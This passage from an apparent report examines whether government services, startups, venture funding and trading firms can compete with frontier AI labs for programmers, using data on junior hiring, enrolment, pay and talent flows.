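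Jang's title comes from a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that every successful technology company will become an AGI company. Jang reasoned that each improvement to a product is harder than the last, so even the makers of a grammar checker might eventually have to build general intelligence. If so, a programmer who wanted to avoid capabilities work would have few employers left to choose from. But a company that needs a better model can rent one from a lab, so its own programmers don't have to train one.

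### What AI skills pay

Estimates of the extra pay for AI skills vary widely. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025) cites one study that put it at about 23%, more than the premium for a master's degree, and a British study that found about 9% for AI and cybersecurity skills. On a $120,000 salary, those premiums would be worth $27,600 and $10,800 a year.

Such figures may overstate what a programmer gains by learning about AI, because people with AI skills may be better paid for other reasons. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem for hiring, though not for pay. Recruiters judged computer-generated CVs that differed in the AI skills they listed. For software engineers, an online AI certificate produced the highest chance of an interview, up to 72%. Such a certificate takes far less time than a degree, so many programmers could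 get one.

Employers outside AI may struggle to make up for lower pay with better conditions. Castaneda and colleagues examined about ten million US vacancies from 2018 to 2025 and found that AI jobs were also more likely than comparable jobs to advertise remote work and parental leave. The difference was clearest at small and medium-sized companies. At the largest listed companies, AI jobs stood out only for language about an inclusive culture. A hospital that offers flexible hours in place of a high salary may therefore be competing with an AI startup that offers both.

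### Fewer students, more graduates

Students have started to turn away from computing. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year US colleges between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026, by 12.3% at two-year colleges, and by 10.4% at graduate level. Enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. Palmer and Knott (2026) note in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth* that only about 46% of institutions had sent in data, so the final figures may differ.

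The decline had begun earlier. MarketWatch (2026) reports that the University of Tennessee had 291 computer science undergraduates in 2015, 672 in 2024 and 555 in 2025. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0% of bachelor's students who began computer science in autumn 2024 were back in college the following autumn, the lowest rate among the ten largest subjects. The rate for engineering was 93.1%.

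The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers North American departments that award doctorates, counted a record 32,266 computer science bachelor's degrees, up 12.8% in a year, and a record 1,351 doctorates. New enrolments fell by 12.9% for bachelor's degrees and 15.0% for doctorates, but most of the new bachelor's students will not graduate until about 2029. Employers will therefore have a large pool of new programmers to choose from for the next few years.

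Some of the missing students have moved to degrees in AI. eWeek's *AI Degree Programs Surge Nationwide, Data Shows* counts 193 bachelor's and 310 master's programmes in AI in the United States in 2025, and reports that the AI master's at the University at Buffalo grew from 5 students in 2020 to 103 in 2024. The Star's *Move over, computer science. Students are flocking to new AI majors* (2025) reports that AI and decision-making is now the second most popular undergraduate subject at MIT. The University of South Florida enrolled more than 3,000 students in a new college of AI and cybersecurity.

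In some statistics, a student who switches from computer science to AI can appear to have left computing. The Computing Research Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs* asked departments whether their survey returns included AI bachelor's degrees, and 36 of the 58 respondents said no. But relabelling probably explains only part of the decline. The Clearinghouse counts a broad family of computing subjects, and in spring 2026 enrolment fell in nearly every major group within it.

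### The loss of junior jobs

Young people have reason to worry about a first job in computing. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a paper from August 2025. (Bharat Chandar is also one of the two academics who publicly explained why they turned down the AI labs.) The study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. The study ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do or speed up, then compares the most exposed two-fifths with the rest.

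Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the less exposed ones rose by about 10%. The number in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had hired fewer young people, not laid off more.

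This 19% covers all exposed occupations, including customer service and office work. For programmers alone, *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes Stanford's annual AI Index, which also draws on payroll records. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and 2025, while the number of older developers at the same firms grew by 6–12%.

The first version of the Brynjolfsson paper gave a headline figure of 13%, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. The newer version uses a simpler comparison, which gives 15% for July 2025 and 19% for June 2026. Of the six-point rise from 13% to 19%, four points are a widening of the gap and two come from the change of method.

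Critics note that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that these occupations had already returned to their 2018–19 relative position by November 2022, and then kept falling. They also get similar results when they allow for rising interest rates or leave out technology firms. However, other researchers, using online profiles and job postings, found that remote work explained much of the pattern.

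Education is a harder objection to answer, because exposed jobs tend to need degrees. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths halved, from 18 to 9 percentage points. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was also 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in a national survey. The researchers present their results as a description of what happened and do not claim that AI caused it.

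Lindsey Raymond of MIT and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft, which owns GitHub, come closer to showing cause. They used GitHub's own records on companies that already stored their code there and reviewed their GitHub contracts on a fixed schedule, set before Copilot existed. Buying Copilot was easier during a review, so which companies got it earlier was close to chance.

A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for one, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring fell 29% at the companies that adopted Copilot because of the review, assuming those companies account for the whole drop. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones did not change. The companies did not lay off more people.

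These results cover large companies and an older generation of tools, up to mid-2025. People whom large companies turn away may find work at smaller ones. But comparing early and late adopters rules out most objections to the payroll study, because interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom affected both groups alike.

### Towards AI, or out of computing?

Fewer junior jobs seem to push people both towards AI and away from it, depending on their career stage. School-leavers can still choose another subject, and many are doing so. Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that 42% of bachelor's students had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI. Not all of them move to something AI can't do. The Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads are Responding to the Rise of AI* found that enrolment in the degrees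 most exposed to AI had risen by 8% since 2017, because growth in subjects such as engineering outweighed the fall in computer science.

People who already had computing degrees mostly stayed in the field, at least up to 2024. The share of young computer science graduates working in computing or mathematical jobs was less than a percentage point below its pre-pandemic level. The Economic Innovation Group suggests that some graduates may be unemployed while they wait for a job in their field, and the worst of the hiring slowdown may have come after its data end.

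Those who stay have good reason to learn about AI. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research group, found that US software postings had risen by almost 15% since February 2025, though they remained 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles made up 71% of the increase in the year to May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs counted in both groups. Companies that adopted Copilot also raised their standards for experienced engineers, who were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a master's or doctorate. Graduates who can't find a first job might therefore stay on for a master's in AI, but probably not many are doing so, since graduate enrolment in computing is falling.

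Meanwhile, people from other fields are learning some AI. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes a psychology student in Virginia who is minoring in AI to improve her chances of getting into a graduate program. Northwestern University has fewer new computer science students but is trying to hire three more professors because so many other students want to take computer science classes. Few of these students are likely to train frontier models.

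Frontier labs probably lose little from the fall in enrolment. They would be less likely to hire the students who give up computing because junior jobs look scarce than the students who stay because the subject fascinates them.

### When AI writes most of the code

Programming has already changed at the labs. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave this figure in an October securities filing. In the third quarter of 2026, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly tell the model what to build, then check its work.

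This means that skill at typing out code counts for less in a lab than it used to, and judgement about what the code should do counts for more. It doesn't mean one engineer now does the work of 45, because a long program may do no more than a short one, and somebody has to decide what is worth building and find the mistakes.

AI's effect on the number of programmers depends on how much more software people want as it gets cheaper. Suppose AI lets one programmer do the work of two. A company that wants the same amount of software needs half as many programmers. If it wants three times as much, it needs 50% more programmers than before. So far, the evidence points to steady or rising demand for experienced programmers and falling demand for beginners.

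A rival employer that recruits new graduates therefore takes less from a lab than it once would have. The lab would lose more if the rival recruited an engineer who designs training systems and can spot a model's errors, but companies are competing hardest for those people. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that someone starting out in 2025 would not be expected to do senior design work until 2030–35, so a job that diverts beginners now would have most of its effect after that.

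### Programming for the public

Government digital services build the websites and systems people use to pay taxes, claim benefits or renew passports. The US Digital Service began in 2014, after the failed launch of the government's health insurance website, and recruited experienced people from technology companies for fixed terms. Another team, 18F, built software for federal agencies. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and closed 18F. Public employers often offer job security instead of high pay, and closures like this make the promise of security less convincing.

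In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, a programme with about 1,000 two-year places at roughly $150,000 to $200,000 a year. The pay is generous for a public job, but the number of places is only about 3% of the computer science bachelor's degrees recorded in one year of the Taulbee Survey. The programme may also be another step towards AI for some participants, because part of the work is to bring AI into government, and technology companies, including some that train AI models, agreed to consider participants for jobs afterwards.

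Health systems need programmers for the software that manages patient records, books appointments and tracks disease. The work has obvious social value, but the slow pace that put Jang off would also deter others who want to see their software in use. Scientific software, such as programs that analyse genomes or telescope images, may appeal more to people who like hard technical problems. But research grants pay for many of these jobs, and the National Institutes of Health has been funding fewer grants. Scientific programmers also work with large datasets and many processors at once, which is useful experience for a job at an AI lab.

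Public employers such as governments and hospitals could now recruit very able new programmers at ordinary salaries, because companies are hiring fewer of them just as universities produce record numbers. But most of those who accept because no company has made them an offer would not have gone to a frontier lab, at least not soon.

### One programmer's choice

Suppose the programmer from the start of this section now has six years' experience and lives in Washington. She could apply for a federal job at grade 13 of the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US government office staff. In 2025 that grade started at about $120,600 in the Washington area. A frontier lab might advertise a similar job at $320,000, an invented figure that excludes any shares.

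| | Federal job, grade 13 | Federal job, top of the scale | Lab job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $120,600 | $195,200 | $320,000 |
| Less than the lab pays | $199,400 | $124,800 | – |
| As a share of the lab salary | 62% | 39% | – |

To choose the grade 13 job, she would have to value its other advantages at nearly $200,000 a year. Scientists have given up about 20% of their pay for the freedom to publish. If she valued public service as highly, the lab's offer would be worth $256,000 to her, still more than twice the federal salary. Even the top salary on the federal scale, which the government could not normally offer someone with six years' experience, would be about $61,000 less than that.

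Slow federal hiring makes the choice harder. Agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, so if she applies to both employers in early January, she might hear from the agency in mid-April. If the lab makes her an offer in February, she has to turn down $320,000 for a federal job she may not get. If the lab rejects her, she may gladly take the federal job in April, but that job won't have drawn her away from the lab.

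A government agency could improve its chances of hiring a programmer by making offers within weeks and by looking for people who already have doubts about working at a lab. It could also recruit programmers earlier, while they are still adding rented AI models to someone else's product. With the 23% premium for AI skills, a programmer earning $120,600 could expect about $148,000 from an ordinary employer that wanted those skills. The government can match that salary within its own pay scale.

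## Startups: how investors' money steers founders to AI

Unlike a government, a startup can offer employees a share in a company that might become enormously valuable, so startups should be among the few employers able to compete with frontier labs for ambitious people. But most founders who want to grow fast need money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and hope that a few successes will cover the losses on the rest. In 2026 these funds put most of their money into AI.

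### Where the money goes

The most detailed US figures come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by a data company and the venture investors' trade association. In the first half of 2026, AI companies took 86.0% of the $412.7 billion that investors put into US startups. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts the share at 82.7% for the first three quarters. If the two figures are comparable, AI's share in the third quarter alone was about 69%.

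The share moves so much because a few companies raise so much. Anthropic's $65 billion round in the second quarter was larger than the total for every US startup outside AI in the whole half-year, although investors had promised $15 billion of it earlier. The rest of the market looks less dramatic:

| US venture funding | AI | Everything else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $38.3 billion | $118.0 billion | 25% |
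| 2021 | $121.2 billion | $237.4 billion | 34% |
| 2023 | $70.6 billion | $95.6 billion | 42% |
| 2025 | $209.0 billion | $110.2 billion | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | $355.9 billion | $56.8 billion | 86% |

At the pace of early 2026, companies outside AI would raise about $114 billion this year, slightly more than in 2025 and a little less than in 2019, before adjusting for inflation. That is far below the total in the 2021 boom, and PitchBook describes nearly all sectors outside AI as stagnant in 2025. But since 2023, the extra money for AI has mostly come on top of what other startups receive.

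The number of deals is a better guide to career choices than the amount invested, because a company needs founders whether it raises $3 million or $65 billion. AI's share of deals was 43.2% in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2025. So even under a broad definition of AI, more than half of the startups that raised venture money were doing something else.

The definition is generous because PitchBook's standard categories rely on broad keyword tagging, as its *Understanding Analyst-Curated Verticals* explains. Thirteen of the fifteen most valuable private companies listed by PitchBook-NVCA carry an AI tag, including Stripe (payments), Ramp (company credit cards) and Notion (note-taking software). The OECD uses a data provider's categories and also searches company descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "neural network". A founder can therefore get a company counted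 as an AI company by rewriting its description.

Other counts are lower. CB Insights (2025) put AI at 51% of funding and 22% of deals for the first three quarters of 2025, and Bain & Company's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at just over a quarter of global funding for the full year. Geography can't fully explain the gap, because American startups received more than half of the world's venture money. If 65% of that went to AI, American AI companies alone would have taken over a third of the global total. For the first quarter of 2026, the law firm Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) gives 61%. All the counts that cover more than one year show a rise, but none of them measures how many founders changed their plans.

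Y Combinator, the best-known startup accelerator, invests $500,000 in each company it accepts and coaches the founders for about three months. CNBC reported that roughly 80% of the companies presenting to investors at Y Combinator's March 2025 event focused on AI. That figure is more than a year old, and Y Combinator may attract unusually many people who want to work on AI. PitchBook-NVCA excludes accelerator funding from its deal counts, so the 43% figure may understate how far a founder's first experience of the startup world tilts towards AI.

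### From investor to founder to employee

AI companies also get better terms. According to PitchBook-NVCA, the median AI company raising a Series A (usually the first large round) in the first half of 2026 was valued at $83 million before the investment, compared with $44 million for other companies. If each raised $20 million, the AI founders would sell 19% of their company (20/103), while the others would sell 31% (20/64).

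AI companies also tend to raise their second round sooner. Of those that raised their first venture money in 2025, 12.1% had raised a second round by the end of June 2026, compared with 6.9% of other companies. This may be partly because better founders choose AI, but a founder deciding what to build sees only that AI companies raise more money sooner and give up fewer shares for it.

Founders can also move into AI easily. Coding tools have made software cheaper to write, and labs rent out their models. Founders don't even have to leave a field they know. In the third quarter of 2026, AI security took more than a third of cybersecurity seed deals (the small early rounds before a Series A), while the total number of such deals fell (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). Someone who had planned to protect hospital networks could instead pitch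 protection for hospitals' AI systems, with most of the same skills and customers.

Some investors doubt this is wise. Nisha Dua of the venture firm BBG Ventures says in the *Venture Monitor* that many funds are backing a "commodity middle" of similar AI products, including some that add little to other companies' models. She looks for founders outside it. But three large firms, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund, raised 48.1% of the money US venture funds raised in the first half of the year, and PitchBook-NVCA expects much of the new capital to go to AI. First-time fund managers, who might have backed something unusual, closed only 53 funds, compared with 146 in all of 2025.

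Early employees have a similar reason to choose AI companies. In the example above, an engineer who owns 0.5% of the company after the round has shares worth $515,000 on paper at the AI company and $320,000 at the other. Either stake may end up worthless, but the AI company is also more likely to raise the money to pay her salary next year.

### When a large company takes the founders

Founding an AI startup can lead to a job at a frontier lab. Large companies have spent billions of dollars on reverse acquihires, deals in which they hire a startup's key staff without buying the startup. The hiring company gets the people quickly and usually avoids the long government review that a merger can bring.

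Character.AI is a good example. Noam Shazeer, one of the Google researchers who invented the transformer, left in 2021 with his colleague Daniel De Freitas after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. Their startup trained its own language models and let people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion, formally for a licence to the startup's technology. About 30 of the startup's roughly 130 employees, including both founders, moved to Google. The investors received about two and a half times what their shares had been worth the year before. The remaining staff kept the app running but gave up training large models from scratch and built on open models.

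Google paid about $90 million for each person who moved, though most of that went to shareholders. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of models. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he left for OpenAI less than two years later. The deal concentrated capabilities work in a company with far more compute and left about 100 people working on an application. A programme that had funded Character.AI to keep Shazeer away from Google would have succeeded for three years, but he was training language models during that time anyway.

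A reader of Schneier on Security suggested that large companies also make such deals to keep rival startups from getting investment, because investors fund the companies that have the talent. That would explain prices that seem too high for the work of a few dozen people, though the buyers may think the people are worth it.

Meta reportedly offered $250 million over four years to a co-founder of a startup that trained AI agents to use computers. The New York Times identified him as Matt Deitke, then 24, and reported that he had turned down about half as much before Meta raised the offer. A founder who owned 20% of a startup would have to sell it for $1.25 billion to make the same amount. Very few companies in any industry reach that price, and rarely within four years. Only a handful of people will get an offer like Deitke's, but it shows other founders that a small AI company can pay off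 even if its product fails.

Labs also buy whole startups. Dominguez mentions an AI company from Y Combinator that went from about $100,000 to $7 million in yearly revenue within twelve months and then sold itself to a major AI lab.

People also move in the other direction. Nolan lists several startups founded by people who left Google DeepMind. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to start Discovery Loop. These companies take people from one lab, but there is little reason to count the departures as losses to capabilities work.

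Some AI startup founders soon return to large labs. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded AI startup, within a year. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that she said being a co-founder was harming her health. According to The Information, she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, lost its chief executive to Meta. Top researchers told Axios that they cared about compute and influence as well as pay, and a startup has trouble matching a large lab's compute or influence.

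### How concentrated AI hiring has become

The broadest evidence on where AI workers go comes from *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). The study traced moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022, using a database of about 535 million employment records from 58 countries. It counted a move as a flow of AI talent if the title or description of the job the person left contained AI terms.

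In 2010, the 10% of firms that hired the most AI workers took 55.8% of those who moved. By 2022, the top 10% took 73.0%. Hiring outside AI remained more concentrated, at about 83% throughout, but the gap narrowed. A firm's past hiring mattered more in AI, however. In the United States, a firm that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with about 1.95 times for other workers.

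The leading firms changed more often in AI than in other work. Li and colleagues measured how central each firm was in the network of workers' moves between employers, and called the top tenth the core. From one year to the next, 72.6% of the US core for AI workers stayed in the core, compared with 90.5% for other workers. A new employer can therefore become a major destination for AI talent. Some employers outside technology had done so by 2022, when the ten most central US firms included JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors. These were enormous companies, though, and they were hiring people to do AI.

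The study's data end around ChatGPT's release, and its AI jobs include much ordinary data analysis. For frontier labs, Nolan reports newer figures from the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At most 40% went anywhere else, including their own startups. Academics who leave for industry also go mainly to large, established firms, so probably only a small share of experienced researchers go to startups, even if startups matter more for young programmers.

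### A startup that pays a lab for every use

A startup that only builds on a lab's model does no capabilities work itself, but its fees help fund the lab's. Suppose a startup with 20 engineers has $10 million in yearly revenue and pays a lab $3 million of it to use the lab's model. If running the model costs the lab half of that, the remaining $1.5 million would pay for four or five engineers at the $320,000 lab salary in the earlier example. If only two of the startup's engineers would otherwise have joined a lab, the startup seems to fund more lab engineers than it keeps away.

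That comparison is too harsh. Anthropic can raise $65 billion at once, so an extra $1.5 million will hardly change whom it hires, whereas people who can improve a frontier model are scarce. Some of the startup's customers would have paid a lab directly anyway. Dominguez quotes an index compiled by Ramp in which 43.8% of businesses were already paying Anthropic in September 2026. But revenue helps persuade investors to put in far larger sums, and suppliers evidently want startups as customers. Dominguez counts 28 programmes that offer startups credits and discounts, including up to $350,000 in credits from Google Cloud and a free year of an Anthropic subscription.

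The product's purpose probably matters more than the fees. A coding assistant may speed up AI research, because lab engineers use such tools too, while a calorie counter does not. Cursor began as a code editor that relied on other companies' models, and later trained its own. In 2026 SpaceX, which had already merged with the frontier lab xAI, announced that it would buy Cursor for $60 billion. An engineer who joined Cursor to build an editor would then work for the owner of a frontier lab without changing jobs.

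So the calorie-counting startup is a reasonable alternative for someone who would otherwise have joined an AI lab. It is a poor use of a charity's money, because investors already fund such companies eagerly.

### A startup that trains its own narrow model

A biotechnology company might train a model to predict which proteins a drug will bind to, and an energy company might train one to forecast electricity demand. Most venture statistics would count both as AI companies, but neither is doing capabilities work, because a better demand forecast does not make a frontier model more powerful. An exception would be a method that also worked for general models, particularly if the company published it.

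The staff are a bigger worry, because they gain experience that frontier labs want. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known narrow model in science. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left the company, according to Zeki. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the work, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two colleagues soon followed. The Financial Times found that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original authors over the previous year, some to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or drug discovery.

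AlphaFold's team worked inside a company that was also building frontier models, so a manager could reassign them to that work. A separate biotechnology company has no Gemini team to move people to. AI companies can still recruit its researchers, but those who joined to cure a disease have some reason to stay, and several of AlphaFold's researchers did move to other scientific work.

An energy startup's effect on AI may depend more on who buys its power than on any model it builds. PitchBook-NVCA reports that data centres are driving demand for steady power from nuclear and geothermal plants. A startup that builds such a plant for a data centre involves no AI researchers, yet it could do more for frontier AI than any forecasting model, because it helps to supply the compute. A startup that sells power to homes and factories helps AI only by freeing power for others to use.

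### Making the alternatives competitive

Investors willing to wait longer would help some companies. Venture funds usually promise to return their investors' money in about ten years, which suits software better than reactors or medicines. Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures, which invests in energy, insurance, retail and supply chains, complains that companies outside the fashionable sectors "end up looking like zombies" to later investors, even when they are growing and making money. A fund with a longer deadline could keep such companies going, but it would not give their founders the terms that AI founders get.

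A philanthropic investor could match those terms by accepting a smaller stake. In the earlier example, $20 million bought 31% of a company outside AI. An investor that accepted 19% instead would give up a stake worth about $7.6 million. Suppose the company had two founders and ten early engineers, and a fifth of these twelve people would otherwise have done capabilities work. The investor would have drawn away 2.4 people at a cost of about $3.2 million each, before allowing for the replacements the labs would hire. That cost is high compared with an ordinary salary but low compared with Meta's offer.

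Founders don't give up shares when they take a grant. In the United States, Congress has renewed the main research grants for small businesses until 2031. In a 2017 study of such grants at the Department of Energy, the economist Sabrina Howell compared applicants ranked just above and just below the cut-off. She found that a first award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, while larger second awards had little effect on that chance. Small grants to many new companies may therefore be a better use of money than large grants to a few, at least where founders need to show that a technology works before investors will consider it.

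Prizes suit people who already have money. In 2004, the $10 million Ansari X Prize went to a team that had built a private spacecraft with more than $20 million from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. An engineer who has to pay rent can't count on winning a prize, so a funder who wanted to draw her away from an AI lab would have to pay her while she worked.

An advance purchase commitment addresses a different risk, that a founder may build something useful and find no buyer. The largest test concerned vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death from pneumonia among young children. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers had to agree to sell at no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. In return, each received an extra $3.50 per dose until its share of the fund ran out. A company that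 promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the yearly target of 200 million, could collect 15% of the money, or $225 million, but only by delivering vaccines.

Michael Kremer, an economist who helped to develop the idea, estimated with two colleagues in 2020 that the programme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved about 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have been vaccinated eventually anyway. Success was also easier than for most such commitments, because companies were already developing the vaccines for rich countries and mainly needed a reason to build more factories. The first two suppliers, Pfizer and GSK, were large established companies rather than startups.

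Frontier, a fund that Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others launched in 2022 with $925 million, promises to buy carbon dioxide that young companies remove from the air. One of its first large contracts offered Charm Industrial, a startup that turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground, $53 million for 112,000 tonnes by 2030, or about $473 a tonne. A founder can show such a contract to a bank or an investor years before the first full delivery. But the company has to pay for its equipment and staff in the meantime, and it carries all the risk that the technology fails.

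People who take jobs in vaccines or carbon removal are mostly biologists, chemists and process engineers, few of whom would have joined a frontier lab. To compete for the labs' recruits, a buyer would have to commit to buying something that programmers and mathematicians can build. A group of hospitals, for example, could promise to buy patient-record software that passed a demanding security test, at a price high enough to interest investors. A startup that built the software would probably pay a lab for AI to write the code, but its founders would have a customer without having to pitch an AI company.

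## Finance and consulting: rivals for the same graduates

Trading firms already compete with frontier labs for mathematicians, physicists and programmers, and they use their own money to do it. Firms such as Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading hire quantitative analysts ("quants") to find patterns in market data and write programs that trade on them. Like AI research, this work involves finding signals in huge, messy datasets, and someone who can make trades run microseconds faster can also help make a chatbot respond faster.

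Bloomberg Law's *Quants Earning Over $300,000 a Year Are Tempted by AI Startups* (2025), which Advisor Perspectives reprinted, describes a rooftop party in Manhattan where Anthropic staff urged about 150 quants to consider leaving Wall Street. At the time, advertised base salaries for new quants reached $300,000. AI companies could offer similar salaries, with shares instead of bonuses.

### What trading firms offer

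Pay has risen since then. 김's *월가·실리콘밸리 '수학천재' 영입전…신입 연봉 100만달러 시대* (2026) puts the usual package for a new graduate at $350,000 to $500,000 at both the top trading firms and the top AI companies. A headhunter quoted in 红星新闻's *硅谷与华尔街争抢20多岁数学天才* (2026) has seen $1.5 million for an entry-level job, and says a profitable trading desk may offer an intern $700,000 to stop them looking elsewhere. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* gives a first-year range of $450,000 to $650,000 for people with doctorates in machine learning, with some at $800,000.

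Very few employers could copy this. Amann (2026), in *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses*, reports that one employee's algorithm can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, and that Jane Street made $10.3 billion in profit in the first quarter of 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026), the firm paid its staff $9.4 billion in 2025, an average of $2.68 million each, which implies about 3,500 employees.

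Software engineers may still earn more at a lab later in their careers. In a pay ranking reported by eFinancialCareers, a finance jobs site, five of the seven best-paying companies for entry-level engineers were finance firms. But Anthropic paid the most to mid-level engineers ($540,000) and senior engineers ($746,000).

The work itself attracts people too. A short-term trading model makes or loses money within days, so a quant soon learns whether an idea was good. The problems also stay hard because competitors adapt. Davies, in *Morning Coffee*, cites Alex Davies of Jump Trading, who contrasts this with translation, where competitors don't change the language after someone builds a perfect system. But he adds that quants spend a surprising amount of time on chores such as checking datasets for the dates of bank holidays.

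Some firms also offer academic freedom. Hedgeweek reports that Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers and G-Research supports 43 doctoral students at eight British universities. Davies says such schemes promise "complete academic freedom", with no expectation that the work will apply to finance. The schemes are partly advertising, meant to persuade young researchers that they could join a trading firm and still belong to the scientific world. They also pay people to learn machine learning, and some of those people may later choose an AI lab.

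Trading firms recruit early. Optiver sponsors chess grandmasters, holds events on campuses and invites students to its offices. It fills about 70% of its graduate jobs from its internships and plans to fill all of them that way. According to Fortune (2026), Jane Street pays summer interns about $5,700 a week. A student who accepts a permanent offer after an internship may never apply to an AI lab.

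However, the firms reject nearly all applicants. Citadel and Citadel Securities received more than 115,900 applications for their 2026 internships and took on just over 350 people (Fortune, 2026). A careers adviser who persuades a brilliant student to choose Citadel over OpenAI may therefore just displace another applicant, who goes to OpenAI instead, unless Citadel is adding places. It is adding some, since its 2026 intern class was its largest ever.

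### Contracts that hold people, except from AI

Many trading firms make employees sign non-compete agreements, which bar them from working for a rival for some time after they leave. Bloomberg (2025) reported that Citadel had extended the period to 21 months for some portfolio managers, while rivals' periods were closer to 12 months. eFinancialCareers' *Citadel's new 21 month non-competes are not even the longest* quotes a headhunter who considers 18 to 24 months standard for quants. Firms usually pay people during this period. By the time a quant starts work at a rival, much of what they know about their old firm's strategies may be out of date.

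American law still allows this in many places. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw (2026) notes that a federal court set aside a national ban in August 2024. A narrower New York bill passed the state senate in 2026 but never came to a vote in the assembly, according to another firm, Herrick.

Trading firms' non-compete agreements generally don't cover AI labs, because labs don't compete with trading firms. California, where most of the big AI companies are based, also largely prohibits non-competes. A quant who wants to leave Citadel for another hedge fund may have to wait nearly two years, but could start at Anthropic almost at once. eFinancialCareers reports that engineers and quants have often spent their non-compete periods at technology companies before returning to finance. Agreements meant to protect trading firms from each other may therefore lead people to take jobs in AI, and some may not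 come back. Johnny Ho, a former quant who co-founded the AI company Perplexity, told Bloomberg that Wall Street had hurt itself with these agreements.

Jane Street has never used non-competes. eFinancialCareers infers from one of the firm's job advertisements that it retains people partly with shares they can't sell on a public market, and perhaps with a cut of the profits from its investments. One of those investments, a stake in Anthropic, gained more than $800 million in value in one quarter of 2025. A mathematician who turns down Anthropic for Jane Street may therefore still profit from Anthropic's success, and Jane Street's trading profits have helped to fund Anthropic.

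Good pay and contracts have not stopped people from leaving trading firms for AI labs. Aron Thomas and Charles Guo left Jane Street for Anthropic in 2025, and both praised their old employer. Guo told Bloomberg that AI was going to change the world and that it seemed important to be involved. Hudson River Trading has lost several people to OpenAI. Agustin Lebron, a former Jane Street trader, suspects that many who leave to "build the machine god" will end up figuring out how to sell things through ads.

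Some people leave AI labs for trading firms. Hedgeweek reports that former Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Iain Dunning, who runs AI at Hudson River Trading, has publicly invited lab researchers who are tired of "orgchart chaos" to write to him. McMurray reports in *A junior partner at electronic trading firm G-Research* that Dunning now sees the labs as less of a threat because they have "become big tech". As labs grow, small firms may appeal more to some of their staff, though a quant who joins Dunning's team will still do machine learning.

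### Consulting, for people who haven't decided

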